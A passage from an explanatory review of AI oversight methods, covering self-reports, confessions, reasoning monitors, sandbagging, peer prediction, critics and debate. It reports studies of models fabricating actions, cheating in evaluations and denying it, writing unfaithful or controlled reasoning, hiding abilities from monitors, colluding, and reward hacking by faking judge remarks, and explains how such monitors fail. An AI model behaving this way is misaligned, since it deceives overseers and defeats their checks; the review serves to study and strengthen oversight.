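Goldman points out that experts who never influence each other may still have learned from the same third person. Two AI models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, even if different companies built them. Asking one model twice can catch a random slip, but the model will often repeat an error it learned in training. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an extra monitor adds to what the others can detect only if it can tell apart some cases they confuse.

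Developers can measure how independent two models are by giving both a set of tasks with known answers and counting how often the second model makes the same mistake on tasks the first got wrong.

### Honesty, accountability and incentives

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks how people with a high-school education and access to the web can decide which scientists to believe. She proposes that they assess three things about each speaker, then look for a consensus among those who pass.

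Anderson first considers expertise, ranking speakers on a scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. A language model has no place on this scale because it can write like a specialist on every subject, and its skill at one kind of task is a poor predictor of its skill at another.

Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, quotations out of context, cherry-picked data and citations that don't support the claim. An overseer can look for most of these in an AI system's work without being an expert, for example by checking three of its citations.

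The third assessment is whether speakers respond to objections from others who know the subject. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution insists that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the same sentence. A layperson can see that this isn't a reply. If the denier had answered falsely that two of the animals were reptiles, Anderson's test wouldn't have caught it, because the answer would have had the form of a rational response.

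Language models rarely fail this test because they are very good at producing the form of a response. They are more likely to give in too easily. A sycophantic model may accept a developer's objection whether or not it is sound, so an overseer can learn more by raising an objection they know is wrong. A model that abandons a correct answer in response isn't responding to reasons, so its agreement with a sound objection is also weak evidence.

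Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts and to suspend judgment until there is one. The consensus is valuable because scientists with different methods and evidence have checked one another's biases, which hasn't happened when ten AI models give the same answer.

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins study incentives more than character. Their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, summarised in slides by Lupia (2004), models a voter who chooses between two options after a speaker calls one "better" or "worse". The speaker may lie, and the voter is unsure what the speaker wants or knows. Without outside forces, speakers persuade only if the voter thinks they share the voter's interests and know the subject. Three outside forces can substitute for these qualities: a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and visibly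 burdensome effort by the speaker.

An overseer can't assume that an AI system trained on approval shares their interests. Whether the system has the relevant knowledge depends on the question. An agent that has just run a command usually still has the command and its output in the text it is working from, but that text may not record why the agent chose it.

Checking an AI system's account of itself works about as well as checking a person's. Penalties for false reports work less well, because a deployed agent loses nothing when a user catches one. Effort is hardly any evidence of what an AI system cares about. A neighbour who takes a day off work to oppose a building plan evidently cares about it, but an AI system gives up nothing to write a ten-page report, and the company pays for the computing.

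### Reports of actions

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. It had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it said it had run Python programs and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop. When a user asked for more detail, the model gave a more elaborate story, so detail alone isn't evidence that a report is true.

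The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a related 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Five models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems by following a set route. Nobody told them to cheat, but each model tried to in some of its 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Attempts included searching for answers online and attacking systems that weren't part of the task. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts.

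After AI models cheated on cybersecurity evaluations, AISI asked them about it. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that they often acknowledged the act but described it as permitted.

"Did you cheat?" combines a question about what happened with one about what the rules allow. An overseer who wrote the rules can answer the second question without help. It is better to ask the agent to list every outside address it contacted, then compare the list with a log the agent can't edit.

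A denial is some evidence that a system didn't cheat, though weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose an agent cheats in 12% of runs, admits it in half of those runs, and never confesses falsely. A denial then lowers the chance that it cheated from 12% to only about 6%. If the agent admitted cheating in 90% of those runs, a denial would lower the chance to about 1%.

### Training a system to confess

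Ordinary RLHF can discourage a model from admitting faults. In 2025, OpenAI tried to counter this with a method called "confessions". After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the score of the original answer. The model often admitted faults that its original answer had concealed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

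Confession training works as long as admitting a fault is the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for honesty. During training, something other than the model has to judge whether a confession is honest. If that judge can't find a fault, a confession that omits it will score as well as one that mentions it. The method is therefore most reliable for faults that somebody could have found anyway, though a model may also learn to confess others.

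A model also can't confess to something it classifies as allowed, and AISI's models often classified their shortcuts as allowed. If a confession instead lists each instruction and describes what the model did about it, the overseer can decide whether the model's actions were allowed.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also text that the model produces, and it may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a private record of how the model reached its conclusion.

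In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to exam questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. According to Exame, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

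Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint that the answer is Paris might lead a model to write down only the facts that favour Paris. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a faithfulness test because they didn't mention the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a good reason not to call every such explanation false, but the text still doesn't show an overseer whether the model used the hint.

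Monitoring written reasoning works best when a model can't do the task without writing its steps down, but fewer tasks now require this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In mathematics, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

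Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March 2026 study in which OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to control their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words or changing its style. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that these models were following explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

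An AI system's reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The two models may miss the same things because they come from the same family, or the reasoning may have made the violations sound justified. In other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't.

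An overseer can record a verdict on a system's actions before reading its reasoning, as with its answer. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is a strong reason to look for one, but reasoning that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that there was none. Help Net Security reports that some of AISI's models wrote hardly any reasoning for the steps the monitor flagged.

### Reports of inner states

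When a model describes its preferences or feelings, the overseer has no log to compare the description with. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) proposes two conditions for treating such a statement as evidence of what it describes. The statement must be about the system that produced it, and the state it describes must have helped cause the statement. A person's "I'm cold" normally meets both conditions.

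Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard chatbot denial, that as an AI it has no feelings, was almost absent from the huge collections of text the models first trained on. It was common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for a later stage. The finished models' answers also changed with the wording of the question and the format of the conversation. When asked to write its own diary, one model described a typical human day.

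Šekrst argues that this is as much a reason to dismiss a chatbot's denial that it is conscious as to dismiss its claim that it is. If developers trained a model to say that it isn't conscious, its denial is evidence about the training. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems, whose training data outsiders can't examine in the same way.

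In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied preferences that researchers can measure. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, one of whom was buying a washing machine. Each character had a hidden set of weights on five features, such as noise and price. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights. The researchers then inferred the weights from a model's own choices and asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state those weights.

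An early version of a 32-billion-parameter model had learned to choose well but described its preferences poorly. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it described had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to describe their new preferences, and two of them gave descriptions that tended to contradict their choices.

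An accurate description could still be a coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues also measured which parts of the models mattered for choosing and which for describing. They then compared the two patterns for 32 pairs of models. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. This suggests that the accurate models drew partly on the same internal information for both tasks.

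These findings are compatible with Šekrst's, because the two studies tested different models on different kinds of state. Together they suggest that a model's description of itself can come from the state it describes, but that an overseer can't assume it does. The washing-machine test also depended on comparing statements with choices. No one has an equivalent measure for "I was not trying to mislead you", and overseers can't yet use a signature found in one narrow experiment to detect whether such a statement is a lie.

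### Claims that a system can or can't do something

A system may also misreport its abilities on purpose. Mahran argues that tests can expose a system that overstates its abilities but not one that understates them.

Suppose a system claims that it can tell the songs of two similar birds apart. An overseer who knows which recording is which can test this by playing it one of each. If the system can't tell them apart and gives the same answer to both, it gets one wrong. It could guess at random instead, but it would name ten recordings in a row correctly only about once in 1,000 attempts.

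Suppose a system can tell two birds' songs apart but reports that it can't. To hide the ability, it only has to give the answers that a system without it would give. If it does this perfectly, no test of its answers can distinguish it from such a system, however hard the questions are. Even an honest system can't fully report its limits. If it confuses two birds whose recordings it heard separately, nothing in its experience of those recordings would reveal the mistake.

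The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The system's answers depend only on what it perceives in the current question, with no memory of earlier ones.
- The claim is about telling things apart. Most skills require this, but it isn't enough for them, since a system could tell the birds apart and still not know their names.
- To refute an excessive claim, the overseer must be able to tell the two cases apart and must test both.
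- To conceal an ability perfectly, the system must know how a weaker system would answer and be able to imitate it.

Mahran proves that a perfect imitation exists but doesn't show that a real system could produce it, and the experiments he cites suggest that doing so is difficult. Li and colleagues told models to do badly on purpose while an AI monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16–36% when they did. Most attempts at concealment therefore failed even when the models knew they were being monitored.

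Researchers can also alter the model, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' internal weights. This normally makes a model worse, but models instructed to underperform got better in all 17 combinations of model and test. A plausible explanation is that the noise disrupted the concealment before it damaged the ability.

An overseer can also get around the limit by using a source that the system doesn't control. Mahran shows that a system can hide only what all such sources miss, as long as the overseer compares them and the system can't interfere with them. Suppose an independent log records which websites an agent visited but not which pages. The log would reveal a lie if the agent denied visiting a site, but not if it claimed to have read the manual there when it actually copied the answer. Asking for a longer explanation wouldn't help, because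 the agent writes that too.

The earlier advice to take reports of failure seriously suits a coding agent whose training has favoured reports of success. It is less reliable in a test for dangerous abilities, where a system that appears to fail may avoid restrictions, so a strategic system would say "I can't do this." An overseer should ask what the system stands to gain from being believed before deciding which of its statements to discount.

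### Scoring sources without known answers

A source's track record can be judged only on questions whose answers somebody eventually learns. Peer prediction methods compare sources when nobody knows the answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) proposes using these methods to evaluate and train AI models that overseers can't check.

A puzzle introduces the idea. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The answer is four rather than the obvious three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. The question appeared in a US college entrance exam in 1982, and whoever set it got the answer wrong.

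Suppose Alice answers four to a math problem and expects Bob to answer three, while Bob answers three and expects Alice to agree. Only Alice has predicted the other's answer correctly. Someone who knows more can often work out what a less informed person will think, and the reverse is harder. An observer who can't solve the problem therefore has a reason to believe Alice.

The basic method assumes that both people answer honestly, start with the same background beliefs and reason correctly from what they know. If Alice wants only to win, she can predict Bob honestly and give a random answer that he will find hard to predict. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider adding a third participant, Carol, who reads Alice's answer and estimates how likely Bob is to give each possible answer. Alice scores well if her answer helps Carol predict Bob's, and Carol scores well for accurate predictions. This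 removes the reward for answering at random, but it gives Alice no reason to report something that only she knows.

Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI models that inspect programs, half of which are faulty, and each is independently right 80% of the time. Carol predicts Bob's answer after reading Alice's. If both models are honest, she will on average give Bob's actual answer a probability of 56%. If both always say "clean" and she has learned to expect this, she will give it 100%, so the useless reports score better than the honest ones. Training could lead both models to this habit without any communication or planning.

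Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied, and including people, so that participants find it harder to coordinate. They describe this as an unsatisfying heuristic and list resistance to collusion as future work. Mixing in questions whose answers the overseer knows would help, since a model that labels every program "clean" would be wrong about those with planted faults. But models could learn to recognise those programs, and the method was meant for questions that overseers can't answer.

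### Which self-reports to rely on

A self-report from an unreliable system can still be a useful lead if it is specific enough for the overseer to know where to look. An unchecked self-report counts as evidence only if the same version of the system has a record of making that kind of statement accurately when it had similar reasons to misreport. An agent that accurately lists the files it changed may still be a poor judge of whether it broke a rule.

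| Self-report | Use as a lead | When it can carry weight |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed these two files." | Open them first, then look for other changes | When earlier lists have matched an independent log |
| "I broke a rule." | Find the action and stop any harm | Usually at once, unless training has rewarded false confessions |
| "I broke no rules." | Little use | When tests show that the system admits nearly all its violations |
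| Reasoning that mentions a shortcut | Search the actions for it | As grounds for an investigation, before anyone confirms it |
| Reasoning that mentions no shortcut | Little use | When the system couldn't have done the task without writing its steps down |
| "I can do this." | Test it on a similar task | When it has passed such tests |
| "I can't do this." | Try another prompt, or retrain the system on examples | When it gains nothing by hiding the ability |
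| "I prefer quiet washing machines." | Compare the statement with its choices | When its statements and choices have matched on similar questions |
| "I was not trying to mislead you." | Check the facts it stated | Not with current methods |

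## Critics, debates and other help from AI

When an overseer can't check an AI system's work or rely on its account of itself, another AI system may help. It could read 5,000 lines of code and report that the program crashes when a list is empty. The overseer can then run the program with an empty list and confirm a fault they would probably have missed. But if the second system reports only that the code is unsafe, the overseer has to decide whether to trust that system too.

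### Critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work:

1. One system produces an answer.
2. The critic reads the task and the answer, and either names a specific fault or reports that it found none.
3. The rater checks whether the fault is real, then judges the answer.

Researchers at OpenAI tried AI critics on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says the critics helped people find flaws but sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues report that the code critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

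Invented faults matter less if the rater can test each report. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. A critic reports a real fault in 16 of them and an invented fault in 12 of the 80 sound ones. A rater who believes every report rejects 28 programs, 12 of them wrongly. A rater who tests every report rejects only the 16 with real faults, and has to run 28 short tests instead of reviewing 100 programs. Both raters accept the four faulty programs that the critic missed.

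Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, using AI judges instead of people. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models they tested, and made no clear difference in the other two.

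In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one, because it was taking the critic's word. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test whether both conditions hold before using a critic.

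A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

### The case for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making the critic an opponent:

1. Two AI systems defend different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
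4. In training, one system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI researcher Sam Bowman says the goal is for a person to fully understand why an answer is correct without deferring much to the model.

The argument that debate favours the truth has three premises:

1. The case for a false answer contains a flaw that someone could find.
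2. The opponent will find it and point it out.
3. The judge will recognise it as a flaw once they see it.

If each of the three premises holds 80% of the time when the ones before it do, the judge will detect only 51% of false answers. The judge must also reject invented flaws in arguments for true answers, or honest systems will lose too.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is a serious problem for the first two premises. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

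*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form that an AI system can judge, but impossibly long in a form that a person can judge. In a debate, one system can break its argument into smaller claims and let its opponent dispute one of them. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The person sees only a tiny part of the argument, so the opponent must know which claims to dispute.

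*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose two systems debate whether a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both systems know the right answer. The dishonest one still argues that the number is prime, by dividing the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none contains a factor.

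Exactly one of those 1,000 claims is false. Finding it would take a huge amount of computing, so the honest system can only guess which claim to dispute, and will probably pick a true one. In this example, the judge could run the fast test instead, but many questions have no such test.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that an opponent says has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can say that about a sound argument too.

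In the 2025 proposal, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim:

1. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover can challenge an estimate, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Together, these estimates imply that about one of the 1,000 claims is false, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs all of them. To rebut the estimates, the prover would have to show which ones are wrong, but it hasn't located the factor either.

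The same method can defeat honest arguments. If a sound argument has 1,000 essential steps and the estimator is 99.9% sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is about 37% if the doubts are independent. The proof therefore assumes that an honest system can find an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. If so, the honest system can win without much more computing than its opponent. The proof doesn't establish how often such arguments exist for real questions.

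A person must still judge the smallest claims correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts will continue to disagree about some of these, such as how much weight to give an experiment. Breaking up a question is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

### Recognising a flaw

Finding a flaw and convincing a judge of it are different skills. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested both at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A critic learned to classify mathematical solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge of the truth.

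Their main experiment trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained the same model to play both solver and critic, the solver didn't learn this trick. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to that peak.

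The critic exploited the judge too. Training rewards the critic for winning, even when it is wrong. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, so the researchers had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words. When they made the judge even weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, although the solver then used capital letters and accusations to win.

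Presentation can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a bias in human judgment. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Only about 30% of people could tell which side had used such a style. The study kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so it shows that style can sway people but not how often it would in ordinary debates.

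People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because physical evidence is a better guide than motive or opportunity, or because the evidence was clearer in some stories. A useful follow-up would test whether judges do better when they have to name the evidence behind their verdict.

### Debates before human judges

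In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters had read the story and could show passages from it to judges who hadn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

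In both experiments, the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't read, so part of the benefit probably came from the debaters' quotations from it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too.

Two more recent studies used claims that people could already have opinions about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, with a total of 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic.

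| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but an accuracy of 57.6% isn't much better than guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered another's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

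Open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own side, is harder for debate to beat. In the detailed results from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a consultant that had chosen its own side, it would need to choose correctly only about 70% of the time for its judges to do as well as those who saw a debate.

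In 2025, Recchia and colleagues noted that no public test had shown a method beating open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. That still seems to be true in December 2026. Carro and colleagues used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, but assigned the side it argued. Elasky and colleagues tested a method that beat open consultancy, but they used AI judges.

Overall accuracy can hide a useful effect, though. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), in which debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall but helped AI judges when the stronger model was wrong. Their own preliminary result, with people who read arguments for both answers, was similar. A company that wants to avoid rewarding false answers might accept a slower method for that benefit alone. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate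 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

### Writing for a weaker checker

A company can also train a system to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers:

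1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They rewarded a stronger model in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for wrong solutions that convinced it.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training and repeated the process.

The verifier learned to reject misleading solutions, so honest solutions had to become clearer for it to accept them. People with little time also became better at checking the honest solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their verdicts. But they became worse at spotting errors in the deliberately wrong ones. A company could choose not to release the deceptive version, but the result shows that a clear style isn't evidence of a correct answer.

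The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier. Someone would have to test whether the clearer style carries over to questions where nobody knows the answer, and whether people can still find mistakes there.

### What to show the rater

Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help for people checking facts. Their AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers focused on those and varied how much of the AI's work people saw.

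People judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help clearly improved accuracy. The table compares people with and without help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
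| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| The same, with confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The AI's full reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy from about 71% to 86%, but people trusted it too much when it was wrong. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, probably because a web page can be informative even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. People who saw two opposing arguments may have ignored both.

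The researchers then used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people with quotations everywhere else. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI alone or the same arrangement with unassisted people (89.3%). Recchia's participants, by contrast, did no better than they would have by copying the AI. But the result doesn't settle the question about open consultancy. On the 280 difficult sentences, people did clearly better with quotations than with a verdict and confidence level, but Jain and colleagues don't report a clear advantage over the full reasoning and verdict, which is closer to what an open consultant provides.

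The benefit didn't last. After the raters had practiced more, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%. Quotations then made no clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A project that gives its raters an assistant should therefore keep a group without one and compare the two regularly.

### Critics that share the system's errors

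A critic that shares a system's misunderstandings will miss the faults they cause, just as an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A critic from a different company may therefore be less independent than the rater expects.

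Criticism can still be useful when the solver and critic are the same model, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. The strong models that Elasky and colleagues tested solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly judged 76–91% of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used one model as both solver and critic.

Elasky and colleagues found that giving the judge a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't help as much as debate. Variety seems to matter more than the number of AIs. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't improve panels of seven copies of one model. The judges on the varied panels also had different personas, so using different models may not explain the whole difference.

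### Something to inspect or a verdict to accept

A rater can test an AI assistant's help by asking whether it would still be useful if the assistant were lying. "This code is unsafe" would be worthless, but "The program deletes the wrong file when two names match" would still be useful, because the rater can create two files with the same name in different folders and see which one the program deletes. A quotation passes the test if the rater can open the source and read the surrounding text. A confidence level passes only if somebody else has measured how often the assistant is right at that level.

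Whether a judge can assess a debate without taking an AI's word for it depends on what the judge can check. If one debater points out that a witness was abroad on the day of the crime, a judge with the travel records can confirm it, but a judge with only the transcript has to choose which debater to believe.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds this idea into a procedure in which a person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, however well the system argues for it. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most 30% of the time, and the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check at most 5% of the time. A false claim then passes each check at most 35% of the time, and passes all of five independent checks at most about 0.5% of the time. Relying on this limit requires establishing both rates for the task and making sure that a failure in one check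 doesn't make failures in the others more likely.

Even help that passes the test can mislead by omission. A dishonest critic could report three real but trivial faults and leave out the serious one. So when a critic reports no serious faults, overseers can justify relying on that only if they have measured what the critic misses.

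## Designing rating tasks for training

A critic can point a rater to a fault, but what the rater has to know depends on the question on the rating form. A rater may need to know some medicine, some law and a lot about the person who asked to answer "Is this reply safe?", but can answer "Does this reply recommend a dose?" just by reading the reply. Researchers have tried several ways of replacing broad questions with ones that people can answer by reading, running or comparing something.

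### One rule at a time

In 2022 DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave each participant a single rule, as they report in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The participant tried to talk the chatbot into breaking the rule, then judged whether it had. The researchers wrote each rule so that participants could apply it without knowing the others.

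Raters can apply a narrow rule without guessing at consequences or at the system's inner life. For example, one rule for the chatbot Sparrow was not to claim to have feelings. A rater can find such a claim in the text without knowing whether a chatbot has feelings.

To test whether narrow rules helped, the researchers had pairs of raters judge 1,078 conversations against specific rules and against a general rule about harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. A classifier trained on the specific judgments also predicted violations better with half the data than a general classifier did with all of it. Raters who agree may still share blind spots, but when two raters disagree about whether a reply broke a rule, at least one must be wrong.

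Participants got the trained Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of their attempts. But when Glaese and colleagues asked people to look for any harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many of them. A chatbot that never insults women scientists may still rarely mention one when people ask about famous scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, training raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Nobody judged Sparrow's honesty; the researchers aimed for correct statements instead because their methods didn't address honesty directly.

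Sparrow's raters also compared replies, but they could mark all the replies on offer as poor. Training then pushed the scores of those replies below zero. This partly makes up for a limitation of plain comparisons, which cannot show that every option is bad.

### Answers with quotations

A few months earlier, DeepMind had built GopherCite, which answered questions with a quotation from a web page. The software allowed it to quote only text that appeared word for word in the page, so raters didn't have to trust the system about what the page said. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters two questions about each answer:

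- Is it plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed more information to be convinced or knew that the answer was false. The two questions detect different faults. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system replied that they are the only fruit that does. It quoted a page that supported this claim, but the claim didn't answer the question.

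Raters found the best system's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

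Requiring a quotation encourages this mistake. Few web pages explain that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so a model has little to quote in support of a truthful answer. Menick and colleagues give another example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. A quotation may also come from an unreliable page or leave out contrary evidence, and raters who see only the quotation can't tell. The two questions therefore work well for claims that a trustworthy source states directly, and poorly for negative claims, statistics and disputed matters.

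Sparrow adopted the method and its two questions. In newer work, AI models do much of this checking. *PRO-Step* (2026), for example, describes training a model to judge each step of an answer twice, once for its logic and once for whether the retrieved passages support it.

### Marking each step

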